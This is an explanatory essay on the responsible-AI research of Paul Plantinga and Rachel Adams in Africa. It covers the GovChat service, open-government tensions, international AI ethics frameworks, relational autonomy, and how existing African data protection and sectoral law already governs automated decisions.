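# Paul Plantinga and Rachel Adams on responsible AI in Africa

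## The two authors and the principles they examined

Responsible AI is the development and use of artificial intelligence in ways that are fair, accountable, transparent and beneficial to society. International bodies have been writing principles for it since the late 2010s, and African governments now draw on them when drafting their own AI strategies. Paul Plantinga and Rachel Adams worked together as researchers at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public research body for the social sciences. They ask whether principles and technologies designed elsewhere suit African states, and they have co-written on AI, open government and public policy since 2019. As far as their publication records show, they have never issued a joint list of principles. Their position is spread across two papers by the pair alone and several with other authors.

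### Two careers

Plantinga has two degrees in electrical engineering from the University of the Witwatersrand and a 2012 doctorate in information technology from Monash University, according to The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. According to his HSRC staff page, he worked in mobile telecoms and internet telephony, then managed open innovation and open data projects from 2012 to 2016 at The Innovation Hub, an agency of the Gauteng provincial government. At HSRC he has managed the Policy Action Network, a project that produces guides to AI and data for South African policymakers.

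Much of Plantinga's other work concerns e-participation, the use of digital tools to let citizens take part in government decisions. Many such projects in Africa have failed, so he came to AI already knowing a good deal about unsuccessful government technology. Plantinga, Dlamini and Gordon report in *Implementing e-Participation in Africa* that the usual explanation is a mismatch of values, both between imported technology and its local setting and between fast-moving digital projects and the routines of public officials. For *Design and implementation strategies for e-participation in South Africa*, Dlamini, Plantinga and colleagues (2025) drew on pilots they ran with municipalities.

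Adams came from human rights law. According to the Paris Peace Forum's profile *Rachel Adams*, she was senior researcher for civil and political rights at the South African Human Rights Commission before she joined HSRC as a chief research specialist. Her first book, *Transparency* (2020), belongs to a series on law. She then led eight co-authors, not including Plantinga, in writing *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa* (2021). Sibanda notes in a review of the same title that the book grew out of a workshop the Human Rights Commission organised in March 2020.

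In 2021 Adams moved to Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, where she directed the AI programme and became principal investigator of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks countries. In *AI in Africa*, Adams (2022) argued that foreign AI products dominate the region and may not fit local development priorities. She later founded the Global Center on AI Governance. The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams* page dates the founding to 2023, but the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) treats 2025/26 as its second year of operation, so its work probably began in earnest in 2024. She also directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Polity published her book *The New Empire of AI* in November 2024, and the World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams* profile names her as a lead drafter of the African Union Commission's continental AI strategy.

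The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which gathers research on AI governance across the continent, connects these employers. HSRC's page *African Observatory on responsible AI* lists Adams as project leader. She led it again at Research ICT Africa, and it is now one of two flagship projects at the Global Center on AI Governance. Plantinga helped set it up, according to a conference biography, ICEGOV's *Paul Plantinga*. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund both the observatory and the index, and the Center's research partners include Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation. Relying on these funders and partners is a little awkward for an argument against dependence on outsiders, but much AI policy research in Africa is done this way, and it does not by itself discredit any finding.

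### What they wrote together

The joint work starts with local government. Plantinga, Adams and Parker (2019) wrote about GovChat, a messaging service between citizens and their councillors, in *AI technologies for responsive local government in South Africa*. In *Introducing the series*, Adams, Fourie and colleagues (2020) opened the Policy Action Network's guides on AI and data by asking whether these technologies could make South Africa more equal.

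Plantinga and Adams then wrote two papers on open government, which covers practices that open government data, decisions and service design to the public and to outside organisations. In *Rethinking open government as innovation for inclusive development* (2021), which they had posted as a preprint in 2019, they warned that such practices can shift power to unaccountable business networks. In *Can open government support innovation for inclusive development* (2021), they went on to examine which values take priority when openness conflicts with legality and impartiality.

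Their later publications have more authors. Plantinga and Adams both contributed to UNESCO's *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa* (2022), a review of how the region uses and governs AI. Adams, Alayande and colleagues (2023) called for evidence from African settings before generative AI, which produces text and images, spreads widely there. Their comment, *A new research agenda for African generative AI*, came out of a workshop in Kigali in June 2023, according to Research ICT Africa's *Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2023). Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) turned to safety in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*.

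In *Beyond the hype*, a public opinion study also published in 2025, Junck, Maliti and colleagues used a set of questions in HSRC's annual social attitudes survey, which is representative of South Africans aged 16 and over. From 3,095 interviews, they found that around two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, which is an obstacle to public consultation on AI policy.

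| Date | Work | Named here as | Number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *AI technologies for responsive local government in South Africa* | Plantinga and colleagues | 3 |
| March 2020 | *Introducing the series* | Adams and colleagues | 4 |
| April 2021 | *Rethinking open government as innovation for inclusive development* | Plantinga and Adams | **2, the pair alone** |
| July 2021 | *Can open government support innovation for inclusive development* | Plantinga and Adams | **2, the pair alone** |
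| 2022 | *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa* | UNESCO | 10 |
| November 2023 | *A new research agenda for African generative AI* | Adams and colleagues | 25 |
| August 2025 | *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* | Segun and colleagues | 25 |
| 2025 | *Beyond the hype* | Junck and colleagues | 7 |

Only the two 2021 papers give the views of Plantinga and Adams alone. Both date from when the two shared an employer, and the July paper still lists each of them at HSRC's Impact Centre. Every joint work since then has at least seven authors, and a view in a paper with 25 authors cannot be attributed to these two in particular. In the 2023 comment, the names after Adams are almost alphabetical, so Plantinga's sixteenth place does not show how much he wrote. The Center credits its researcher Samuel Segun with leading the safety paper. HSRC's catalogue lists seven authors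 for the opinion study, but the Center's annual report credits only Leah Junck and Imani Maliti.

### Three frameworks that do not bind

Responsible AI is a broad term. *Whose responsibility*, a review of African writing on the subject by Eke, Nkwo and colleagues (2026), uses it for both the ethics and the governance of AI, meaning the theories and practices that aim to make systems ethically responsible, socially acceptable and lawful. Software alone cannot meet that standard. A program that sorts patients by urgency may be responsible in a hospital where a doctor can overrule it, but not in a clinic without one.

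The OECD and UNESCO both define AI broadly, including systems that follow rules written by people and systems that learn patterns from data. For rule-based systems, regulators check how people configured the rules and whether the system runs as expected. For learning systems, they check the training data, later updates, and the accuracy and fairness of the predictions.

Most of the shared vocabulary comes from three international texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries with no African member, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. In them, the OECD calls for AI that respects human rights and democratic values and is transparent, secure and accountable. It also asks governments to invest in research, build data and computing infrastructure, prepare workers for change and cooperate across borders.

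An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, mainly for the people who build and use AI systems. The group gave them seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability, and put its advice to governments in a separate document. The guidelines have no legal force, but the EU later passed binding rules in its AI Act of 2024.

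The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted in November 2021, gives states the most direction. It sets out broad values, then more specific principles, then policy actions. Under it, governments should set up a procedure for assessing the ethical impact of AI that public authorities use, with outside oversight. They should also consider a national commission for AI ethics, involve many groups in making policy, and keep their rules in line with international human rights law. People should be able to find out whether they are dealing with a machine and ask for a human instead.

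These principles do not legally bind states, but UNESCO describes its recommendations as "possessing great authority" and expects them to shape national legislation. A government with few specialists can easily end up using a detailed voluntary text as the first draft of its policy, because the text is available and there is no local alternative. In that case, who wrote the text matters more than its legal status would suggest.

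Eke and colleagues object that global frameworks treat fairness, privacy or transparency as if each had a single meaning everywhere, when in their view one regional tradition has been presented as the norm. They base this on 63 works, ranging from journal articles to blogs. They included academic works only if they were in English and by African scholars, and they assumed from the start that the debate was mostly critical. The review is therefore better evidence of what the criticism contains than of how many African researchers share it. The criticism also fits some frameworks better than others. African governments had no vote on the OECD or EU texts, but they did adopt the UNESCO Recommendation, which a unit of South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research had a central role in developing.

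### What autonomy means, and to whom

Autonomy is an example of a principle whose meaning can change while its name stays the same. In most global texts, it means individual choice. A rational person decides for herself, and AI should not deceive her or decide in her place. Rules of this kind include the right to refuse a machine and ask for a human, and the common provision in data protection law that nobody should face legal consequences from a fully automated decision.

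Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that in many African contexts autonomy is a relation between people. An individual cannot exercise it alone, they say, because she is "connected to and is a person through others". Suppose a lender's app scores a borrower by reading the contacts on her phone. If she understood the terms and agreed to them, someone who sees autonomy as individual has little reason to object. Someone who sees it as relational must also consider the people in her contacts, whom nobody asked, and how it would affect her relationships with them if the lender started calling them about her debt.

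The contrast is somewhat less sharp than it looks, because the UNESCO Recommendation, a global text, also uses relational language. One of its four founding values is life in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". But its specific protections mostly go to individual users, and those are the parts a legislator can copy.

African law already accommodates the wider view. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, protects individual rights such as dignity, a fair trial and free expression. It also protects collective rights, which belong to peoples, including the rights to self-determination, to their natural resources, to development and to a satisfactory environment. The Charter links the two by requiring individuals to exercise their freedoms with due regard to the rights of others and the common interest. Unlike the three AI frameworks, it binds the states that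 have ratified it. A community that loses control of data about itself could at least try to frame the loss as a collective wrong under the Charter, although its drafters did not have AI in mind. Most data protection law would treat the community's members only as separate individuals.

After a webinar on AI governance, HSRC quoted Adams on the chance to advance "truly African values" in regulating AI, whether from African human rights law, which emphasises traditional communities and state sovereignty, or from ethical systems that centre the community. These sources can conflict, since a government that invokes sovereignty over data may be protecting a community or overriding it. Eke and colleagues would probably also resist the phrase "truly African values", because they want many traditions to coexist and reject any new centre for AI ethics, including an African one.

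Much writing on AI in Africa appeals to relational values, but the philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that these values cannot guide policy until someone spells out what they require and how to balance individual against collective rights. For example, a community's elders might agree to let a company record their language for a speech recognition system, while one speaker objects to the use of her voice. An official would have to know who may consent for the community, whether the objection invalidates that consent or only removes one recording, and who can demand a remedy if the company later sells the data. Under the Charter both the speaker and the community have a claim, and the official cannot determine which comes first by appealing to relational values.

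## 2019 to 2021: AI in local government and the limits of openness

In 2018 South Africa's national department for local government and a private company launched the GovChat messaging service. The company planned to add AI in later versions. In their 2019 chapter, Plantinga and colleagues asked whether such systems would make municipalities more responsive, including to people who had trouble reaching them.

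### The service and its planned AI

Residents could use GovChat through a website, WhatsApp or USSD, a text menu that works on basic phones. They could send a query, look up service requests, rate a police station or school, and offer blankets or food for their ward councillor to collect. The department expected GovChat to reach more than 16 million people. Version 2, planned for 2019, was to add AI responses and "Predictive Trend mapping". Version 3, planned for 2020, was to accept questions in ordinary language. Plantinga and colleagues took these plans from slides for a university colloquium in October 2017, so they were assessing planned AI features rather than working ones.

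They thought the idea had promise. Officials were struggling to handle many queries from several channels at once, and the City of Tshwane, which includes Pretoria, already hoped that AI would acknowledge and combine repeat complaints. The target of 16 million was ambitious but perhaps not absurd, since MomConnect, a health department messaging service for mothers, had more than two million subscribers.

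Access was the most obvious problem. They cite a figure of 53.7% for the share of South Africans who were online. Coverage was worst in rural areas, where people had the most to gain from contacting a councillor remotely. Prepaid data cost more in South Africa than in most of Africa. USSD works without a smartphone but carries much less information, and voice assistants were mostly in English.

Privacy was harder to separate from politics. A municipality that analyses public social media posts can answer complaints faster, but it can also watch its critics or try to steer emerging issues. Johannesburg was upgrading its street cameras for facial recognition, and people had already used social grant recipients' data to exploit them. Plantinga and colleagues add that some officials resist technology that might expose mismanagement, and tools for holding local government to account depend partly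 on these officials.

### When officials cannot explain the system

If a municipality used software to sort applications for free basic water, a household whose application was rejected might want to know why. POPIA, South Africa's main data protection law, refers to giving people "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of automated processing. European legislators debated a more extensive right to explanation when drafting the EU's data protection regulation. Plantinga and colleagues doubt that either is feasible or useful for complex, adaptive AI.

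Their reason is that a right to an explanation is only useful if the official can give a good one, and many municipalities lack the technical skills to explain even the ordinary data processing in platforms like GovChat. AI makes this harder, and a system that keeps adapting may have changed since it rejected the household. The official could forward a paragraph from the supplier, which might satisfy the law but would give the applicant nothing she could use to object.

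So they put more weight on what government must do before anyone complains. They want a reasonable standard of explanation that covers both AI and simpler automated decision-making, where a computer system wholly or partly makes decisions about people, with or without machine learning. They also want principles of "algorithmic accountability" that national and local governments can adapt. Under these principles, data processing should be accurate, non-discriminatory and auditable, and people should be able to seek redress. They borrow the outer limit from the African Union's rule against significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

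They propose putting these principles into practice through algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews, usually done before launch, of how an automated system may affect people. Much of this work needs no technical training. For example, a ward committee can work out which households have no documents to upload, or where a rejected applicant would go for help. Plantinga and colleagues value the assessment mainly because it can start a broad discussion of what a technology would mean locally.

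They do not settle who would run the assessment or whether a bad result would stop a project, and a municipality in a hurry could hold the discussion and then ignore it. Some of the work, such as testing whether error rates differ between groups, also requires the skills that municipalities lack. The regulator under POPIA was not yet fully functional in 2019, so it could not readily have done this work for them. The argument is a good reason to add assessments, but a less convincing reason to expect little from a right to explanation, because a legal duty to explain can also push a municipality to refuse software that its supplier will not explain.

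### Small data and who controls it

AI developers have little training data from many regions and population groups, and a single municipality has few records of its own. A model trained on few records can overfit, meaning it learns quirks of those records and predicts badly for anyone else. People are also easier to identify in small datasets. For example, a village's only deaf schoolteacher can be identified even after her name is deleted. Linking records across departments helps planners but increases this risk, so data managers may have to find and mask identifying details such as town or education.

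Plantinga and colleagues are wary of easing the first problem by collecting more data. AI projects, along with national and global data initiatives, put pressure on local offices to collect more and better data, which feeds "an extractive local-global pipeline". Residents supply the data, but others decide how to use it and may keep most of the benefit. The authors would start from "small data", which people collect and use locally, and they look to data cooperatives and data commons as ways of organising it. Members of a data cooperative jointly control the body that holds their data and decide who may use it. In a data commons, a community shares data under agreed rules.

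If residents held their GovChat complaints in a cooperative, they could let the municipality use the complaints to plan pipe repairs but refuse a lender who wanted them for credit scoring. That would answer the objection about control, but the municipality would still have too few records for a reliable model, and neighbours could still recognise one another in the data. Running the cooperative would also probably require legal and technical help that poor communities cannot easily afford. Plantinga and colleagues suggest exploring both models but describe no municipality that uses either.

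Their eight recommendations include the accountability principles, the impact assessments and new business models that give data contributors a stronger role. They also ask government to:

- improve public understanding of science and AI;
- decide what legislatures and independent regulators should oversee, and build up their capacity to do it;
- use privacy, competition and criminal law to discourage unnecessary processing of personal data;
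- help developers prevent discrimination and re-identification;
- support research on translation and on interfaces for different settings.

Throughout, they want AI to supplement face-to-face contact with local government, not replace it. They do not rank the items on their list by priority or give costs, which is a real gap because almost every item needs skilled staff.

### What became of GovChat

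GovChat grew quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people used it to find testing sites and deal with social grants. In *Meta ‘Buy or bury’ in the spotlight in SA*, Dingley (2026) quotes its former chief financial officer, Tandi Haslam, who puts the peak at more than 12 million WhatsApp messages a day. The company also claimed to serve up to 13 million people. The company's own figures measure traffic rather than how many problems councillors fixed. Haslam says GovChat combined anonymous data to give departments a real-time picture. This sounds similar to the planned trend mapping, but it is unclear how much of the planned AI ever ran.

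GovChat depended heavily on WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook, now Meta. In July 2020 WhatsApp signalled that it would remove GovChat for allegedly breaking its data and user-protection policies, according to Daily Maverick's *Competition Tribunal ruling in GovChat case could be a game-changer*. GovChat complained to South Africa's Competition Commission, which investigates abuses of market power. WhatsApp answered that the dispute raised no legitimate competition issue and was before the wrong forum, according to a summary by the law firm Werksmans. GovChat said removal would force it out of the market after it had spent more than R50 million on its technology.

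The Competition Tribunal, which rules on such cases, barred Facebook from removing GovChat while the investigation went on, as McLeod (2021) reported in March in *Facebook interdicted in fight with South Africa’s GovChat*. ITWeb reported that the Tribunal also found WhatsApp "at least, prima facie dominant" in smartphone messaging. In March 2022 the Commission referred the case for prosecution and proposed a fine of 10% of Meta's South African turnover. Stuff's *facebook charged with anticompetitive behaviour* (2022) quotes the Commission's view that WhatsApp's terms for business users "are designed to shield and insulate Facebook from potential competition".

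GovChat won these rounds but still collapsed. Mzekandaba (2023), in *GovChat dream turned into ‘nightmare’, says founder*, reported that it was in business rescue, a South African procedure for companies in financial distress. Its founder, Eldrid Jordaan, had resigned as chief executive. He blamed Facebook and WhatsApp for much of this and spoke of millions of rand in legal fees. By December 2025, GovChat was describing itself as a "dormant shell", according to Daily Maverick's *Competition Tribunal tests limits of GovChat evidence in Meta dominance case*. The Tribunal ordered Meta to disclose more documents that month, but the main trial had yet to start. Dingley, a law-firm partner who sympathises with GovChat, wrote of its "continuing fight" in June 2026. Without a final ruling, it is hard to know how much of the collapse was due to the dispute rather than existing weaknesses in the business.

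Plantinga and colleagues examined access, privacy, skills and data, but not what would happen if the owner of the main channel withdrew it. They mentioned competition law only as a way to protect personal data. A municipality that followed all eight of their recommendations could still have lost its messaging service.

### Openness and the companies that gain from it

Plantinga and Adams came closer to the problem in the first paper they wrote as a pair, posted before WhatsApp acted against GovChat. It is about innovation for inclusive development, meaning innovation that poor and excluded people help to shape and benefit from. Supporters of this idea and supporters of open government had come to favour the same methods, in which government, technologists and users design services together and markets and digital technology play a large role. Plantinga and Adams argue that governments which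 adopt these methods uncritically risk passing responsibility and trust to "largely unaccountable global and national network enterprises".

The paper covers open data, open access publishing and open technology platforms. A city might, for example, publish its bus timetables and leave others to build the app. A company with engineers and servers is more likely to do that well than a residents' association. If the city then stops maintaining its own service, passengers depend on a firm that they cannot vote out and that may owe them no explanation. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Plantinga and Adams put more hope in grassroots networks of civic technologists working at the edges of official programmes, and ask how such groups can keep a meaningful relationship with the state. GovChat gives some reason for caution, because its South African founder had a social purpose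 and official backing but was still vulnerable to the platform's owner.

There is still a good case for openness, since a resident who cannot see a municipality's budget has little chance of challenging it. Open Cities Lab's *When Open Data Misses the Streetlight* (2026) credits South Africa with serious progress, including national portals such as Vulekamali and Municipal Money and a data-sharing framework that several municipalities are piloting. Adams and Adeleke's *Assessing the potential role of open data in South African environmental management* (2016) called for steps to ensure that citizens could get the data and make meaningful use of it. Meeting that condition would largely address the bus timetable problem, though it costs money.

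### Four ways of letting outsiders in

In the July 2021 paper, Plantinga and Adams turn from information to the relationships between officials and outsiders. They start with Karl Popper's idea of an open society, in which people may challenge any doctrine, and Willmoore Kendall's 1960 objection that a society which makes free speech its highest good judges everything else by it. Plantinga and Adams think openness can become the same kind of standard. An official who insists on a tender then looks like an obstacle to innovation, when she may be protecting legality and impartiality.

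To test this, they analysed policy documents, speeches, news reports and project descriptions from 2008 to late 2020, starting from the government's 2019 white paper on science and technology. They examined four instruments.

Open policy-making brings other departments, business and civil society into decisions about innovation. A 2007 national plan for an "information society" relied on many committees to do this and fell short of expectations. Plantinga and Adams conclude that broad participation achieves little without the National Treasury's influence over budgets, which is a problem of coordination more than of legality.

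In brokering, a public agency connects people who have a problem with people who may have a solution. The OpenIX platform hosted more than 80 innovation challenges between 2013 and early 2019, about 70% of them on social problems or public services. Its host, The Innovation Hub, where Plantinga used to work, wanted to move towards commercial work. A politician can also act as a broker without meaning to. During the Western Cape drought in 2018, the province's white premier publicly praised a water-saving device by a white inventor. Critics on social media said that the device copied a black student's design, which the inventor denied. Many people saw favouritism in the praise, although it cost no money and broke no procurement rule.

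Co-creation means that officials, users and firms design a service together. The pair report from their own experience that partners are often unprepared for how long this takes. Small entrepreneurs attend many meetings before there is anything to sell, while procurement officials deal with unclear goals and disputes over who owns the idea. Large consultancies have the time, and can use their access to shape what government thinks it needs. The paper's example is McKinsey's advisory contract with Eskom, the state power company, which turned out to be illegal.

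Legality matters most directly in procurement. The City of Tshwane supported a public WiFi project through grants, but the auditor general later found the payments irregular and the city phased out the contract. Plantinga and Adams see more promise in two-stage bidding, in which officials first discuss needs and possible solutions openly with suppliers and then choose among competing bids. This takes skilled buyers, and a public body that lacks them and hires consultants again puts confidentiality and impartiality at risk. Independent experts on the evaluation committee can reduce that risk. Plantinga and Adams also support publishing more detail about contracts and letting department heads, instead of one accounting officer, appoint bid committees.

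That last proposal points to an ambiguity in their argument, because openness can mean either publishing information or letting outsiders work closely with officials. Most of the failures the paper describes come from close working relationships, and Plantinga and Adams note the irony that public-private partnerships can make government less transparent. The Eskom contract looks more like a case of too little openness, since a private firm gained from access that its rivals and the public did not have.

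Supporters of open government would draw a different lesson from such cases. *Analysis of the South Africa IRM Report*, an essay published by the Open Government Partnership, attributes the country's problems to engagement that is not serious enough. It adds that more formal forums will not reach most South Africans, because they do not belong to organised civil society. Plantinga and Adams would probably accept much of this, since they too worry that panels of recognised experts reproduce the exclusion they are meant to cure. Unlike these supporters, they ask public programmes to recognise that values conflict and to balance them through suitable institutions and legislation. They do not specify what form those institutions should take, because they think it depends on the context. In their earlier preprint, *Open government and innovation for inclusive development* (2019), they looked especially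 to grassroots networks for a remedy, whereas the abstract of the published version stresses institutions and legislation.

A study of one country can show that these conflicts happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are, and the pair did not compare open projects with similar closed ones. They acknowledge that starting from one department's white paper overstates that department's role. Some cases also depend on South African conditions. The dispute over the water device was so strong because of the country's racial history, and the WiFi payments came to light because an auditor general checked them. Where auditors are weaker, the same irregularity might go unnoticed, and a researcher working from public documents would count the project as a success.

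### Inequality and human rights

Both papers concern innovation in general, but the two authors were applying similar doubts to AI. In their 2020 guide, Adams, Plantinga, Willem Fourie and Vukosi Marivate attribute South African interest in AI to global trends and the competitive edge it appears to offer, neither of which is a reason to expect that AI will reduce inequality.

Adams examined the law in more depth in the 2021 human rights book that she led, a policy guide to the "fourth industrial revolution", a label that South African officials use for AI and related technologies. According to Sibanda, the book argues that government should narrow gaps in infrastructure and knowledge before it introduces advanced digital services, because policy that ignores existing inequality is likely to widen it. The book urges caution about AI in policing and the courts, where South African use was still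 at an early stage. It also recommends human rights impact assessments, which are similar to the algorithmic assessments in the GovChat chapter, and more capacity for the bodies that enforce the law, including the Information Regulator.

Sibanda admires the book but thinks it puts too much emphasis on drafting regulations in a country that already has elaborate institutions for protecting rights. He thinks carrying out the rules is harder, because it requires support from the officials who deal with the public every day. He also thinks the book says too little about how technology could narrow social gaps. His point about officials also applies to the GovChat chapter, because an impact assessment will not protect anyone if the staff who run the service have neither the time nor a reason to act on it.

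## 2022 to 2024: Global principles set against existing African law

At the Cape Town launch of HSRC's guides on AI and data in March 2020, Alex Comninos of Research ICT Africa doubted that South Africa needed an AI policy. He pointed out that more than a hundred documents on AI ethics and principles already existed, according to Research ICT Africa's *Why do we need an AI policy in South Africa?* He thought the country should build on its human rights framework instead. He warned that AI-specific policies are often voluntary and led by companies, and could distract from strengthening existing regulation. Adams chaired the panel, and Michael Gastrow of HSRC was the discussant. Four years later, Gastrow was one of six authors, led by Plantinga, who made a more cautious version of Comninos's argument for twelve African countries.

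### Taking stock of Southern Africa

Plantinga and Adams first helped to map government policies. Their 2022 study for UNESCO, written with eight others, covers Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They wanted partly to rebut the idea that it was too early for the region to take the ethics of AI seriously, and showed that people there already used AI in many fields. They examined uses in health and social well-being, climate and the environment, education, and labour. They derived the ethical risks from these uses and from the policies, and ended with recommendations.

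The policy mapping takes up 38 of the report's 89 pages and the recommendations take up four, so the report is probably more useful as an inventory than as a plan. The mapping includes a count of how often certain keywords appear in policy and legislation. This shows what lawmakers were talking about, but it can miss relevant law, because an act that makes a company answerable for its automated messages may never mention artificial intelligence.

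In their 2023 comment on generative AI in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Adams, Plantinga and colleagues called for a research agenda that would let each place work out its own strategy, and for a critical mass of evidence on risks and benefits to support any use at scale. According to Research ICT Africa's *Nature publication amplifies African voices in AI*, the comment came out of a Kigali workshop, funded by the Gates Foundation, on methods for building that evidence where resources are short. In the same article, Adams said the authors wanted to show that Africans could "establish and drive our own strategies".

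It makes sense for a health ministry to wait for evidence before choosing a chatbot for its clinics. This approach is harder to apply to everyone else, because a student with a phone can start using a chatbot without waiting for a study. Governments will often have to act under existing law before that evidence is available.

### The case against AI exceptionalism

*Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, a 2024 paper by Plantinga, Kristophina Shilongo and colleagues, is about the law that African countries already have. Adams is not an author, but the paper's grant was for the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which she led. Shilongo and another author, Oarabile Mudongo, had also worked with her on the UNESCO study.

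The paper criticizes AI exceptionalism, which means treating AI as so unlike earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. Plantinga and colleagues argue that officials who believe AI has unique powers will hope for too much or fear too much, and will want a special response in either case. Mauritius's AI strategy describes AI as able to "learn, reason and decide at levels similar to that of a human", and Egypt listed staffing projections under the heading "AI decides, human implements". Plantinga and colleagues think such language can leave local officials feeling that they have less control than they do. Older law treats automated systems more plainly. Under Botswana's 2014 act on electronic transactions, the person for whom a system was programmed is responsible for its automatic messages, unless someone can prove that the system did not run as programmed.

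When governments give AI a special response, it is usually a national strategy, often with a new council or task force. But a data protection authority may already have powers over automated decisions, a central bank may supervise lenders' models, and a competition commission may be investigating online platforms. A new AI body then either repeats their work or has to negotiate with them over who is in charge.

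Duplication is a bigger problem where specialists are scarce. A government with few specialists can staff a new commission only by taking people from an existing regulator, so it is likely to hire consultants or rely on the companies that know the technology. Plantinga and colleagues fear that officials will become even more dependent on consultants and that elites will dominate policy further.

Existing powers go unused, partly because people forget them. New groups of advocates form around each technology and may not know what has been done in neighbouring sectors. Officials and politicians change jobs and take their memory of earlier efforts with them. Plantinga and colleagues propose policy learning as a remedy, which means using experience from other countries, other sectors and earlier technologies to design or adjust policy.

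They are also wary of the regulatory sandbox, a popular tool in African AI strategies, in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. The regulator and a few firms may learn a lot from each other while the public learns very little. Pilot projects and public-private partnerships carry the same risk, especially when the technology is proprietary and the contract confidential, and they can tie a government to one supplier's business model. Plantinga and Adams made a similar point about co-creation in 2021. The 2024 paper describes a more encouraging case, the Digital Malawi Project, which the World Bank finances. Its managers post regular updates on bids and awards, and the public can lodge grievances.

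The argument is plausible, but Plantinga and colleagues rely on other scholars for most of these effects and do not trace a case in which a new AI body weakened an existing regulator. A supporter of new bodies could also argue that an overworked data protection authority may never address AI unless someone is responsible for making it do so.

### Twelve countries on paper

The research partners worked in ten of the twelve countries: Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Plantinga and colleagues added Benin and Egypt to include one case each from West and North Africa. They collected national policies, laws and drafts, mostly from 2018 to 2023, searched them for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, and then read the relevant parts more closely.

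They sorted the results by the policy areas of the voluntary UNESCO Recommendation. Using a global framework to look for local strengths is a little odd, but the Recommendation is broad, and they added to the framework as they went. They looked closely at strategy and consultation, human dignity and autonomy, and a few sectors such as finance. They left out health, although it is a priority in most national AI policies elsewhere.

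Plantinga and colleagues also left out court decisions, departments' internal policies and the state of implementation. Leaving out implementation is a serious gap in a paper about capabilities, because a law adds little capability if nobody applies it. Rwanda, for example, had published an extensive policy on protecting children online four years earlier, and they could not tell whether anyone had carried out its recommendations. Without case law, they cannot show how judges interpret the important phrases. The sample includes only one country each from West Africa and North Africa, too few to represent those regions, and is mostly English-speaking. Overall, the paper provides good evidence that many relevant laws exist but much weaker evidence that they work.

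### A refusal under Zambian law

Many African data protection laws restrict automated decisions, and Plantinga and colleagues consider Zambia's law typical. An automated decision might be a lender's software rejecting a Lusaka market trader's loan application within seconds.

Section 62 of the Parliament of Zambia's *Data Protection Act, 2021* prohibits a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similar effects on a person. The lender can avoid the prohibition if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a written law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A loan app will probably have asked for her consent when she signed up. In that case the lender must still provide safeguards, including a human being to whom she can put her side and contest the decision. She may also:

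- ask what data the lender holds about her, where it came from, and the "basic logic" of the automated decision;
- have errors corrected, and restrict use of the disputed data while the lender checks it;
- complain to the Data Protection Commissioner, and appeal to the High Court within 30 days of the Commissioner's decision;
- ask a court for compensation if a breach of her rights has caused her damage.

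These rights are fairly strong. But if the lender employs a clerk who looks at the score and presses a button, the decision is arguably no longer "solely" automated. The prohibition and the right to human intervention may then no longer apply, even if the clerk has never overruled the software. The trader can still see and correct her data. Her right to the basic logic is less certain, because it applies only to "automated decision making", and the Act's definition of "automated" depends partly on whether a person reviews the messages in the ordinary course of business.

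South African credit bureaus already make a similar distinction in their code of conduct under POPIA, where they maintain that their members "do not provide decisions or even the basis for a decision on credit". If the bureau only supplies information and the bank only consults it, it is hard to identify an automated decision by either.

The Act does not apply if the lender uses no personal data. The lender might, for example, study repayment totals by district and stop offering loans in hers. She still could not borrow, but she would have nothing to inspect or contest, because nobody would have made a decision about her as an identifiable person. The loss falls on the whole district, and a collective right under the African Charter fits it better than anything in the Act.

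She might be even worse off if a government agency had refused her a social grant. Section 67 limits her rights "to the extent necessary" when an organisation processes data for a task in the public interest or in the exercise of official authority. She could dispute how much of a limit is necessary, but the Commissioner who would hear her complaint has an office inside a government ministry.

Zambia's Parliament did include one safeguard that does not depend on her complaining. Under section 46, an organisation must assess the impact on data protection before it uses personal data in an automated system with legal or similarly significant effects. The section omits the word "solely", and the exemptions in section 67 do not apply to it. The required assessment resembles the algorithmic impact assessment that Plantinga and Adams recommended for municipalities in the GovChat chapter, although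 the organisation does not have to publish the result.

### What banks and polluters already do

Some sectors have regulated computer models for years without calling them AI. Since the financial crisis, new international rules and the spread of models have led many African banks to adopt model risk management. Typically a bank lists its models, has people who did not build a model test it before use, and keeps comparing its predictions with what happens. These checks apply whether or not the model counts as AI, and whether or not a clerk presses the button. The trader gains only indirectly, because banks do this mainly to avoid losses. A model that turns away good borrowers in poor districts could pass every test as long as it made money.

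South Africa's rules on air pollution have a more public purpose. A dispersion model predicts how emissions will spread, and a code of practice specifies acceptable models and requires enough information for the authorities to make a decision. In the related environmental impact assessments, affected people can learn about the method and object to the outcome. A municipality could use a similar procedure for software that sorts benefit claims. The comparison works less well for software that learns, because the physics of dispersion stays the same, but a model retrained on new claims may behave differently and need approval again.

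Older methods need checking too. Concern about AI has prompted researchers in French-speaking Africa to point out biases in the Leopold matrix and the Fecteau grid, two established scoring tools for environmental assessments. This is a small benefit of the attention to AI, and Plantinga and colleagues accept that this attention has also deepened understanding of how unequally algorithms affect people.

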